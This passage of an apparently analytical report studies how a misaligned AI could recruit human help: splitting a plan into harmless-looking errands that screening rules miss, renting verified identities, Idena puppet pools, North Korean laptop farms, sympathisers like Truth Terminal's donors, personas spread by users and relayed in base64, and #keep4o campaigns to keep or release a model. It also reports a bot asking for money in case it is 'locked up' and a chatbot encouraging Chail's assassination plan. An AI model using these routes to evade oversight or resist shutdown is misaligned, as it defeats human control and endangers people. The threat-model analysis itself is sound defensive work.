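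The number of abusive postings is also uncertain. The six classes add up to 35, or 12% of the postings, but Mehta and Deshkumar count 51, or 17%, when they test their screening rules. They report 34 correct hits for a rule that looks for many workers at low pay. But at most 30 of the classified postings could have sought several workers, because those about login codes and posing as someone else sought one each. Some of the 51 must therefore lie outside the six classes, and readers can't tell what was wrong with them.

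Some postings classed as abuse could have come from an honest developer trying out a new tool. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance postings asked people to phone a library about its opening hours, and the cold drink in Barcelona also counted as relevant to security. Abuse of this kind does not depend on AI. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people did the hiring.

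The paper's summary gives a median price of $25 for abusive work, based on all postings except two joke offers of about a million dollars each. But the median was $13 or less in four of the six classes, which contain 30 of the 35 postings.

Karnofsky left open how many people an AI would have to approach for each one who agrees. The study gives a first, rough answer for paid work. One posting for fraudulent email accounts, at $15 per worker, drew 87 applications from 841 views, or about one for every ten. The request for help with login codes drew 79 applications, and a posting linked to the interview job drew 72. The site averaged one application for every 19 views, so workers seem to have been keener on the email job than on ordinary ones. But the paper gives two different totals for applications. The one-in-19 average uses the table's total of 29,953, which matches the sum of the channels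 listed there. The text gives 50,953, which would raise the average to one in 11, close to the email job's rate.

Applications do not show how many people completed the work, and some applicants may not have realised that it was fraudulent. The study has no data on how many viewers reported the posting, which is the other half of Karnofsky's gap. Postings that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed on the site until they closed.

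Few applicants got work. Workers filled 295 of the 12,049 places offered, or 2.4%, though the paper's table gives 0.8%. According to the paper's text, 97.4% of postings had found some or all of their workers, which can't be right, since 168 of the 303 postings were still open and 50 had been cancelled. That percentage seems to come from dividing the 295 filled places by the 303 postings.

Some clients may get small tasks done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The client gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 postings marked as completed, 35 list no worker as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that the practice is widespread, though clients may have closed jobs for other reasons. If an AI got small tasks done this way, there would be no payment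 for the payment checks to examine.

### Seven rules for screening postings

Mehta and Deshkumar then asked whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules and applied them to the same 303 postings. The rules looked for:

- words about opening accounts (8 postings flagged)
- shared passwords (4)
- payment or contact outside the site (18)
- login codes (1)
- impersonation or demands for confidentiality (2)
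- many workers at low pay (35)
- paid following on social media (5)

Some postings broke more than one rule. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, of which the coders considered 51 abusive and one harmless.

Results this good are unlikely elsewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after they had finished labelling, and they say this prevents circularity. The order did keep the rules from influencing most of the labels, but Mehta and Deshkumar also knew which postings the rules had to catch, so it is unsurprising that the rules missed nothing. The rules did influence the labels in two borderline cases, which the coders settled on calling "abusive" after the rules had flagged them. If the coders had called both harmless, three of the 52 flags (6%) would have been wrong. Mehta and Deshkumar also left obvious spam and test postings out of the count of false alarms. A fair test would use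 postings from a later month that they had not seen.

Clients would also adapt. Mehta and Deshkumar call their rules a minimum and expect a careful client to get around several of them. The study still supports the modest claim that the site was carrying requests for fraud so blunt that a word search could find them. An operator could remove those requests with little effort, which would stop careless clients.

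### One plan, four errands

A more capable client would post nothing blunt. Suppose an AI agent is organising a surprise birthday lunch in a park. It posts four jobs:

1. Photograph the bandstand at noon on Tuesday, to see how busy it gets.
2. Phone the park office and ask whether groups may bring their own chairs.
3. Carry twelve folding chairs to the bandstand at half past twelve on Saturday.
4. Collect a box from a bakery and give it to whoever is standing beside the chairs.

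No posting mentions a birthday, and only the agent's records contain the whole plan. Each of the four workers could truthfully describe their errand to a friend or a police officer and still not know what it was for.

None of the seven rules applies to any of these jobs. In the study the rules wrongly flagged one of 252 harmless postings. At that rate, the chance that they would stop at least one of the four errands is

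1 − (251/252)⁴ ≈ 1.6%

and they would do so by accident. A cleverer filter would do little better, since the text of each posting doesn't contain the information it needs. JURIST makes the same argument with a harmful goal in place of the lunch, and adds that the platform pays for each errand automatically, without anyone on its side seeing enough to understand the whole.

If one account posts all four jobs, a reviewer who reads them together can work out that people will gather at the bandstand on Saturday, but not whether the gathering is for a birthday or a protest. If the agent spreads the jobs over four accounts, somebody has to link the accounts before they can ask what the gathering is for.

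Splitting a job also has drawbacks for the agent. If a job is split into four errands and each worker completes theirs 80% of the time, all four succeed only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The agent can hire spare workers, but then more people see part of the plan. Even a platform with many profiles may not have anyone suitable nearby. Teletica mentions a $40 parcel collection in San Francisco that went undone for days.

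Some jobs can't be split into tasks that each look harmless. A request to open an account for a stranger, or to take an interview as somebody else, looks suspicious even on its own. Of the 35 postings in the six classes, 18 asked workers to open accounts, pose as somebody else or help with a login. Screening individual postings works best against requests like these, where the worker is selling the use of their identity.

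### Identifying the client

An operator could also ask clients to identify themselves and could tell workers when a client is an AI. HCAMag's *AI's latest side hustle* points out that a posting may come from an agent that an anonymous developer runs from another country and funds with cryptocurrency.

RentAHuman could easily tell workers how a job was posted, because its server already recorded which postings came through the API and MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar want the site to show this channel and to label agents accurately, so that workers know when they are being hired by an AI. With such a label, the TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot would have seen the answer on the screen. Workers might still accept the jobs, though, and those on RentAHuman signed up expecting to work for AI. The label would also miss an agent that uses the ordinary website through a browser or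 has a human helper post the jobs.

Verifying the client's identity doesn't catch a coding assistant that hires people through its user's account without telling the user, because the account belongs to a genuine developer. The operator would have to ask that developer for approval. Mehta and Deshkumar propose requiring human approval for postings that go beyond set limits on price, number of workers or type of task, and adding similar controls to the software that connects agents to the marketplace. An AI acting without its user's knowledge would then need the user's consent, or access to the channel through which the user gives consent. This is a real obstacle, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the purpose of the task.

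A willing helper can pass the identity check and approve every job for the AI. The platform would still have a name to give the police, which it may not have now. If it allowed only one client account per verified person, the AI would need four people to lend their names to spread its four errands over four accounts.

Identity checks would also shut out some honest clients, as RentAHuman's country filter already shuts out workers in Iran. The site had roughly a thousand profiles for every job in the October count, so it has little reason to make hiring harder. A platform that verified its clients while its competitors did not would probably lose some clients. Payment companies or legislators are more likely than the platforms to push for verification.

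## Renting and buying verified identities

If RentAHuman verified its clients, an AI without a passport would need an account verified in someone else's name. People already trade in such accounts. Some delivery riders without the right to work rent them from people who can work legally, and some North Korean programmers use borrowed or stolen identities to get American jobs.

### How a remote identity check works

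A bank or exchange that never meets its customer usually runs a KYC check in four steps:

1. The applicant photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software reads the details, looks for signs of editing and, if the phone can read the document's chip, verifies the issuing state's digital signature.
2. The applicant takes a selfie. Software scores how closely the face resembles the one on the document and accepts any score above a threshold.
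3. In the liveness check, the applicant may have to turn their head or follow a moving dot.
4. The company compares the name, date of birth and address with official or credit records, and looks for the name on sanctions lists.

If everything agrees, the company opens the account. Afterwards it mostly recognises the customer by a password, a phone number or a device.

In *Account renting exposes the limits of current gig worker screening*, Ananthanpillai distinguishes three processes that gig platforms tend to group together as "verification". Identity verification establishes who applied, background screening establishes whether that person is eligible, and authentication establishes whether they still control the account. Ananthanpillai runs a company that sells identity checks, so he has a commercial interest, but the distinction is sound. The four steps above establish only who applied.

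### Invented people and lent identities

An AI could get through the four steps as an invented person, using a forged document and a generated face. Adler and colleagues warn about faked selfies and say that live video calls also often fail against highly capable AI. They urge standards bodies to reconsider how much they trust selfie checks.

With a lent identity, the AI forges nothing. A real person shows their own passport and their own face, then hands over the login.

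Suppose the check catches a share *d* of forgeries and wrongly rejects a share *f* of honest applicants. A forger gets through with probability 1 − *d*, and so needs 1/(1 − *d*) attempts on average, which is ten if *d* is 90% and a hundred if it is 99%. Someone who lends their own identity gets through with probability 1 − *f*, whatever *d* is, because the check can't distinguish them from an honest applicant. A perfect forgery detector would therefore stop every invented person but would not stop lenders, and it would probably increase the demand for them.

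A stolen identity is backed by genuine records, but the thief doesn't have the owner's face, so the selfie and liveness check may still expose the theft. An employer or platform that checks only documents and databases lacks this protection.

### What riders pay for an account

The clearest prices come from food delivery. The Sun reported, and LBC repeated, that people in Britain were renting out their accounts for as little as £40 a week in mid-2025. In Hong Kong, account holders collected HK$3,000 (about US$385) a month, according to Sing Tao Headline's *入境處打擊黑工外賣員拘12人 揭蠱惑送餐員將平台帳號租借謀利* (2026). The riders earned about HK$500 a day, so the rent took about six days' pay each month.

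American sellers advertise rideshare and delivery accounts on Facebook Marketplace and Instagram. In CBS News' *If you don't have a license, there's no problem*, the veteran driver Sergio Avedian says a middleman will supply a working Uber, Lyft or delivery account for a few hundred dollars. CBS reporters posing as renters wrote to several sellers and quickly got replies. Two sellers said the renter didn't need a driving licence.

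Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* reports that one in four gig workers in a TransUnion survey had rented or sold access to an account. TransUnion sells identity checks too, and Ananthanpillai describes the same survey as covering accounts that workers had "rented or shared", which might include briefly lending one to a relative. Even so, the practice can reach a commercial scale. Singaporean prosecutors allege that one borrowed foodpanda account made 2,321 deliveries between February and June 2025, or about 15 a day, according to The Straits Times' *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work*. A British "courier-broker" told researchers writing for The Conversation that some account holders run businesses renting out several accounts along with the equipment.

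These riders want accounts to earn a wage, while an AI might want one for something worth far more or far less. The prices are still useful because they show how much it takes to persuade an ordinary person to break a platform's rules, and often the law, for a stranger.

### Idena's human pools

An organiser who wants hundreds of accounts has to find hundreds of people. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes how organisers did this on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 that aimed to give every verified human one vote and an equal reward.

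Idena ran an online version of a pseudonym party, without documents or biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to complete six picture puzzles that bots of the time could not solve. Hardly anyone could solve two sets at once, so nearly every account needed its own human.

The network also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's rewards as a stake. Anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the stake, and doing so cancelled the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's money and then the stake, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit this design with preventing a trade in accounts during the period they studied.

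Organisers paid people to keep attending the sessions where Idena members solved puzzles to prove they were human. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people willing to do the puzzles, or to find others who would, for local currency. Some members logged in through modified software that hid the private key from them, so they proved they were human for accounts they never controlled. An Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts. Images from an Egyptian operator showed children taking part, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought it was a game.

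Each account earned roughly $2 to $14 a round for at most half an hour of work. The median wage in Indonesia is about $0.72 an hour, by the paper's estimate, so an operator could pay the local rate and keep most of the money.

In March 2021 Idena allowed members to delegate their accounts openly to a pool. This made pools visible but also cheaper to run, because an operator could use one network node for the whole pool instead of one per account. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, which peaked at 15,778 accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues traced the transactions of the 31 largest pools to 23 operators. They estimate that these operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards, and that the top three controlled 19% of the accounts.

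The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is strong. Accounts in the same pool acted at the same moment or one straight after another, and sent their tokens to the same wallet. The evidence that members were "puppets" who didn't know what they had given up is weaker, since members who had knowingly hired an operator would leave the same traces. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that real customers would have produced some complaints, lawsuits or advertising, and they found almost none. Only the Russian and Indonesian operators, with about 14% of the accounts, admitted to paying people. Nikulin also founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. For an AI collecting accounts, it hardly matters whether the members understood the arrangement.

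In December 2020 Idena began putting watermarks on its puzzle pages to alert members who were working for somebody else, but the human farms kept growing. Giving each pool one vote, however many accounts it held, worked better. By May 2022 the larger pools had 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes. But the rule depends on operators declaring their pools in return for lower costs, and an AI trying to stay hidden would pay the higher costs instead of declaring its pool.

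### World IDs for sale

World ID had the simpler problem of outright sales. In May 2023 sellers on Chinese social media and shopping sites offered verified accounts for World's app, supplied by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and a July 2023 article alleged that an ID had at one point cost $30. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who cite both reports, argue that such sales show a lack of protection. They expect that once a system prevents sales, organisers will pay people continuously, as they did on Idena. The alleged $30 price is a poor guide to today's price because it is three years old and World was much smaller then.

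Buterin considered sold and rented IDs in a July 2023 essay, "What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?". He favours letting people register again and cancel their old ID. A buyer can't be sure an ID will last if the seller can return to the scanner the next day and cancel it. Idena's stake deterred buyers in much the same way. World planned to let people replace their IDs at an Orb but had not done so by December 2023, according to Ohlhaver and colleagues.

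Re-registration is much less useful against renting, because a lender who collects money every month has a reason to leave the ID alone.

In a later essay, which DL News covered, Buterin argues against a single global ID per person and prefers several overlapping systems that leave people a choice. He had written in 2019 that a second identity should be much harder to get than a first, but that making it impossible could do harm. This is reasonable for someone worried about coercion and state power, but each willing helper could then supply more than one account, as with the several issuers that Adler and colleagues propose.

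### North Korea's remote workers

American sanctions bar companies from knowingly employing North Korean programmers, but the programmers get hired through helpers who supply a name, an address and a way to be paid.

From 2021, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called Upworksell.com, where foreign IT workers could buy or rent stolen American identities to find work on freelance platforms. He managed as many as 871 of these "proxy identities", according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*. His clients found jobs at 40 American companies.

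The employer then posts a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. A paid host there installs remote-access software so that a worker in China appears to be logging in from, say, Nashville. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. Christina Chapman, who ran one from her own home, also filled in identity forms for the workers, according to Fortune (2025).

Didenko's clients used money transmission companies to send their wages abroad, so they did not have to open a bank account in person. Much of the income was reported to the tax authorities under the names of the people whose identities the workers were using.

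| Helper | Role | Money | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Hosted laptops, filled in identity forms | $176,850 in fees | 102 months, July 2025 |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Supplied identities, paid hosts | Over $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months, February 2026 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Ran laptop farms | Scheme earned over $5 million | 108 and 92 months, April 2026 |
| Matthew Knoot | Hosted laptops | $15,100 in fees | 18 months, May 2026 |
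| Erick Prince | Hosted laptops, supplied workers through his company | $89,000 in fees | 18 months, May 2026 |

The Wangs' scheme placed workers at more than 100 companies and used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Both men pleaded guilty, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

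The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* has the fullest figures, covering Knoot and Prince. Knoot's hosting lasted about 13 months, until the FBI searched his home in August 2023. At least four companies paid over $250,000 in wages and then spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. Prince helped at least three North Korean workers over about four years, and the wider conspiracy reached more than 64 companies. Over those periods, Knoot earned an average of about $1,200 a month and Prince about $1,800.

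Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth American hosts sentenced in five months. The government's estimate that the whole scheme brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year dates from a 2022 advisory. Nobody outside North Korea knows how many hosts the FBI hasn't found, so the convictions may reflect more prosecution rather than a bigger scheme.

An AI seeking remote work would need much the same help, and it could do the job itself. The employers in these cases checked the identities of the people they hired, but the genuine records they relied on belonged to somebody else, such as the "Andrew M." whose name was on Knoot's parcels. Making new staff collect their laptops in person, with a passport, would have exposed most of these stolen identities, but it would not have caught an American who took the job in his own name and let someone else do the work.

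The laptops did leave a trail, since every parcel had a delivery address and every address had a tenant.

### The monthly cost of *N* accounts

Suppose an organiser wants *N* accounts on a service that allows *k* accounts per person. The organiser needs *N*/*k* people. Each charges a monthly rent *r*, and a new recruit costs *c* to find. Every month a share *q* of the recruits lose their accounts to revocation, and the organiser replaces them. The monthly cost is

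(*N*/*k*)(*r* + *qc*)

Take *k* = 5, *r* = $20, *c* = $30 and *q* = 0.1. These values are illustrative. Then

10,000 accounts: 2,000 × ($20 + 0.1 × $30) = $46,000 a month
100 accounts: 20 × ($20 + 0.1 × $30) = $460 a month

Recruiting everyone at the start costs another $60,000 or $600, once.

At $4.60 a month per account, a spammer who earns a few cents from each account has to give up, but someone who needs a hundred accounts for a single valuable purpose can easily afford them. Checks of this kind make mass operations more expensive but do little to stop small groups.

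The limit on accounts per person, *k*, affects cost the most. Lowering it from 5 to 1 makes everything five times as expensive. Doubling the revocation rate adds only 13% to the cost. Even if the service revoked every account every month, the cost per person would rise only from $23 to $50, because replacements are cheap.

Real rents can be far above $20. At the Hong Kong price of about $385 a month, with one account per person, 100 accounts cost about $38,800 a month. Five accounts cost $1,940, which a small business could afford.

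The formula leaves out the risk that a helper goes to the police. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of doing so in any month, the chance that none do that month is 0.99 raised to the number of helpers. For 20 helpers, that is 82% in a month and 9% over a year. For 2,000 helpers, it is about two in a billion in the first month. The 1% is a guess, and Idena's operators kept going for years with hundreds of people, though many of those people may not have known there was anything to report. For an AI whose helpers do know, this risk could matter more than the rent.

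### Repeated face checks, bound devices and revocation

A platform can recheck the account holder's face after sign-up. On 30 June 2025, after British ministers met the three largest delivery companies, Deliveroo said it would check riders' faces daily, and Just Eat moved from monthly to daily checks, according to Biometric Update's *UK delivery apps increase face verification checks as widespread account sharing alleged*. The companies had already introduced right-to-work checks and acted against thousands of accounts over the previous year, but the Home Office said illicit account sharing continued.

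Daily checks suit delivery work because a rider using a rented account is somewhere else in the city from the person whose face is on file. An AI running a rented online account doesn't have this problem, because the lender can stay at home with the phone and look into the camera whenever the app asks. This is a nuisance for the lender, as monthly renewal of a credential would be, but the account still passes the check. Some riders have also found help with the checks. According to Biometric Update, the Financial Times quoted a Facebook page offering to put renters in touch with someone who could "sort" the selfie check.

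Frequent checks also reject some honest people. If a daily check wrongly rejects one honest rider in a thousand, about 3% of honest riders will fail at least once in a month. Uber Eats removed Edrissa Manjang in April 2021 after repeated mismatches and accused him of sharing his account. Manjang, who is of African descent, blamed racially biased software and brought legal claims. The mismatches alone don't show whether he shared his account or the software failed.

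Device binding ties an account to one phone or computer, usually through a key that stays on the device. This makes it harder to sell a login to someone far away. The laptop farms show its limit, since a host in the right country kept the employers' own machines switched on. Device binding does force an organiser to keep one physical device per account and have somebody look after it. Spreading a thousand phones across a thousand homes takes a thousand hosts, while keeping them all in one flat puts them on a shared internet connection, which platforms can notice. In July 2025 the Home Office announced an agreement with the delivery companies to detect patterns of misuse and suspend shared accounts quickly.

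Revocation punishes a lender only if a new account is hard to get. A courier who loses an account in their real name may lose a livelihood, unlike someone who enrolled in World ID only for the tokens. Criminal penalties add to the loss. Hong Kong arrested four account holders alongside eight riders, and Singapore charged three alleged lenders, who, like the riders, face up to a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. Britain has extended right-to-work duties to businesses that use individual subcontractors, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026). This gives the platforms a reason to check accounts more carefully.

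Penalties should raise the rent and make recruits harder to find, at least among people who know what they are lending. An organiser can still look for people who don't know, or who live where nobody will prosecute them. Idena's largest known pools were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt.

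## People who help an AI without being hired

A sympathiser who believes an AI deserves help may open an account, rent a server or carry a parcel for it in their own name and at their own expense. The monthly rent in the cost formula for rented accounts is then zero. They pass an identity check as any other person would. They also keep the account and do what the AI asks, so binding the account to a device or requiring a daily selfie reveals nothing, and there is no transfer for payment checks to detect.

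The evidence on unpaid helpers comes from people who gave a chatbot money, spread its texts, campaigned to keep it running, or took its encouragement seriously. Nobody has documented a misaligned AI recruiting sympathisers for a plan of its own.

### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey released his chatbot Truth Terminal on X in June 2024. Burt Helm of The Information describes him as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Ayrey had trained the bot partly on conversations from an earlier project in which two AI models talked to each other endlessly, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The bot posted shock humour and musings about existence, and within weeks it claimed to be sentient. It had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen noticed it.

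Andreessen negotiated with the bot in public on 8 and 9 July. Squiffs, in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, quotes the bot asking for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model, and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up" or in case it could no longer earn money. The bot also pitched a token that only people who engaged with it could buy. Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin.

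On 10 October an anonymous developer launched GOAT, a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) named after an obscene meme the bot kept posting about. Traders who had bought GOAT coaxed the bot into discussing it, and the bot then publicly endorsed it. The coin's market value rose from $4,000 at launch to nearly $300 million soon afterwards, when the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*. One X account wrote that Andreessen had paid to help an AI "escape into the wild" and that the AI had "spawned" the coin. DL News reports that GOAT doubled in value that day while readers repeated the story that the bot had created it.

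The AI did much less of this than the story suggests. According to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*, Ayrey admitted that the bot often relied on human discretion and that neither he nor the bot had created GOAT. He could change its code or shut it down at any time. Squiffs describes the account as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence" but later mentions its human operators. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the bot autonomous in *Truth Terminal*, but they too credit the coin to the anonymous developer. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopaedia and a weak source, quotes Ayrey as writing that he managed the wallet himself.

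The bot contributed posts, which attracted a donor, a developer and a crowd of traders. The traders had a financial interest in helping it, and Protos argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey. If an exchange had asked who owned the wallet, the correct answer would have been Ayrey. The answer would be the same for an owner who did whatever his bot told him, so the check could not distinguish that owner from Ayrey.

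### Users who spread chatbot personas

Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes Reddit users who had no obvious financial motive but posted on behalf of a chatbot. She searched hundreds of accounts by hand, perhaps thousands, to find them. Such posts were rare before 2025 and became much more common at the beginning of April. Most of the users had been talking to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and reported that it had "awakened". They introduced the chatbot's persona to strangers, often in a joint post. Their old interests gradually disappeared from their accounts, until in some cases the chatbot was writing nearly every comment.

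*Parasitic AI*, which Lopez wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, reports that the user went on to a larger project in about 30% of the cases. Many projects spread texts that she calls seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. A spore is a longer record of one persona that lets a user re-create it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Copying a persona this way doesn't copy the model, so the persona has the abilities and restrictions of whatever system runs it next.

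Other users wrote manifestos, some with the stated aim of getting the persona's ideas into the training data of future models. Some campaigned for AI rights, including a right to memory. In one case, two users relayed messages between their chatbots in base64, an encoding that most people can't read but any computer can decode. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were passing on. The messages she decoded included a ban on lethal force, a schedule for posting on social media, and a list of roles for recruits, whose first task was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report back. Lopez doesn't say whether anyone followed the plan.

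One commenter on Lopez's post objected to the word "parasitic", arguing that users who think they are giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble are acting out of misguided altruism, which isn't very mysterious. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. The motive matters because an altruist may stop on learning that the being they are helping doesn't exist, as some did. One user gave up after six months when another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the claims and the ChatGPT persona admitted that it had been trying to please. A user who enjoys feeling chosen has more reason to ignore such a challenge.

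Lopez collected accounts that fitted the pattern and gives no total, so her 30% is a share of the people who were already most deeply involved. Private conversations can be even more extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who gave the chatbot evidence that it wasn't sentient, including accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Another user concluded that OpenAI was committing genocide and that they had to kill its employees. These extreme cases can't show how common such beliefs are.

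### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o to get it back, and succeeded once.

| Date | Demand | Known size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Restore GPT-4o | 1,482 English posts on X from 381 accounts in nine days | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| February 2026 | Cancel its retirement | Petition with over 21,000 signatures | OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February |
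| October 2026 | Publish the model's weights | Unknown | Undecided on 11 October |

The first row comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% said that the user depended on it for work. The campaign later grew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, though this is a count of posts, not people.

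OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) calculates as about 800,000 people. The number of petition signatures given in La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) equals 2.6% of that number. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, some Chinese users, who reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks, reportedly wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in OpenAI.

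An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the pleas he received, which he found "a bit hair raising". Lopez, who quotes him, first thought that GPT-4o had been lucky to attract such defenders but later became less sure. Luck still seems the better explanation, because these users wanted the model back and already wrote with it, so they would naturally have used it to write their pleas. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o started the campaign.

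A personhood check would have shown OpenAI how many people were complaining, which is useful when 381 accounts produce 1,482 posts, but it would not have shown who composed the messages. Each sender was a real customer, and asking a company to keep a product is legal.

The newest demand matters more for a misaligned AI. On 7 October 2026 a long-standing campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The proposal would let OpenAI keep the training data and methods secret. Publication would let anyone run the model, and OpenAI could never withdraw it. GPT-4o is old, and stronger open models exist, so this request probably adds little danger. But if the users of a misaligned model won the same concession, they would give it access to computers that its developer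 can't turn off, which is what Karnofsky's AI needs allies for. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that attachment strong enough to make users oppose a model's retirement is a safety concern in itself.

### Jaswant Singh Chail, 2021

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a crossbow and had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Earlier that month he had discussed the plan with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika.

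*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the exchange, though it mistakenly places the arrest at Buckingham Palace. When Chail said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." It called his purpose "very wise", and when he asked whether he would manage it, it told him he would. According to Krook, the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The judge sentenced Chail to nine years in 2023.

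Chail had a mental illness and brought the idea to the chatbot himself. Replika in 2021 was a weak system that tended to agree with its users, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing a goal. The case is therefore poor evidence that an AI can talk an unwilling person into violence. It better supports the idea that a person already close to acting may need only agreement, which any chatbot can supply. An identity check would not have stopped him from buying the crossbow, because Britain let any adult buy one without a licence and he was old enough.

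### What the persuasion experiments measured

Chatbots have become far more persuasive since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI models moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did.

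| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

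The last row compares the debaters with the AI's result in the second experiment only, which was slightly higher. Prizes of up to £1,000 gave everyone except the random laypeople a reason to try hard.

Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did.

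In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything matters more for an AI looking for helpers, and that share was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the difference in average gift therefore came from larger gifts.

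The effects also faded. In September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

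These results imply that an AI can match or beat a skilled human recruiter who works by text, and it can hold many conversations at once. They don't show that it can persuade a stranger to risk prison. The participants had chosen to take part in paid surveys, and all they could give up was a pound they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the results may differ when the stakes are higher. Someone recruited for a crime would also have to stay persuaded while preparing for it, possibly for weeks.

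The experiments could also understate the danger because participants talked to the AI for a median of 10 to 14 minutes, whereas Lopez's users talked to theirs for months. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. An average also reveals little about the few people who would do far more than everyone else.

### How many believers an AI would need

All these cases give some support to the view that devotion is too rare and unreliable to worry about. About half the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting about their personas after August 2025. Those users were also conspicuous, because they flooded forums until moderators removed them. She lists heavy drug use and mental illness among the strongest predictors of who gets involved, which suggests that many would struggle with a demanding secret task. The opposing view is that an AI with hundreds of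 millions of users needs only a tiny fraction of them to help. If one in a million is willing, that is still hundreds of people, and Karnofsky's scenario for a world with scarce AI requires only a handful.

Rarity matters less than what the unwilling people do. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each agrees with probability *a*, reports the approach to someone who acts on it with probability *b*, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that the AI gains *k* helpers before the first such report is

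(*a* / (*a* + *b*))^*k*

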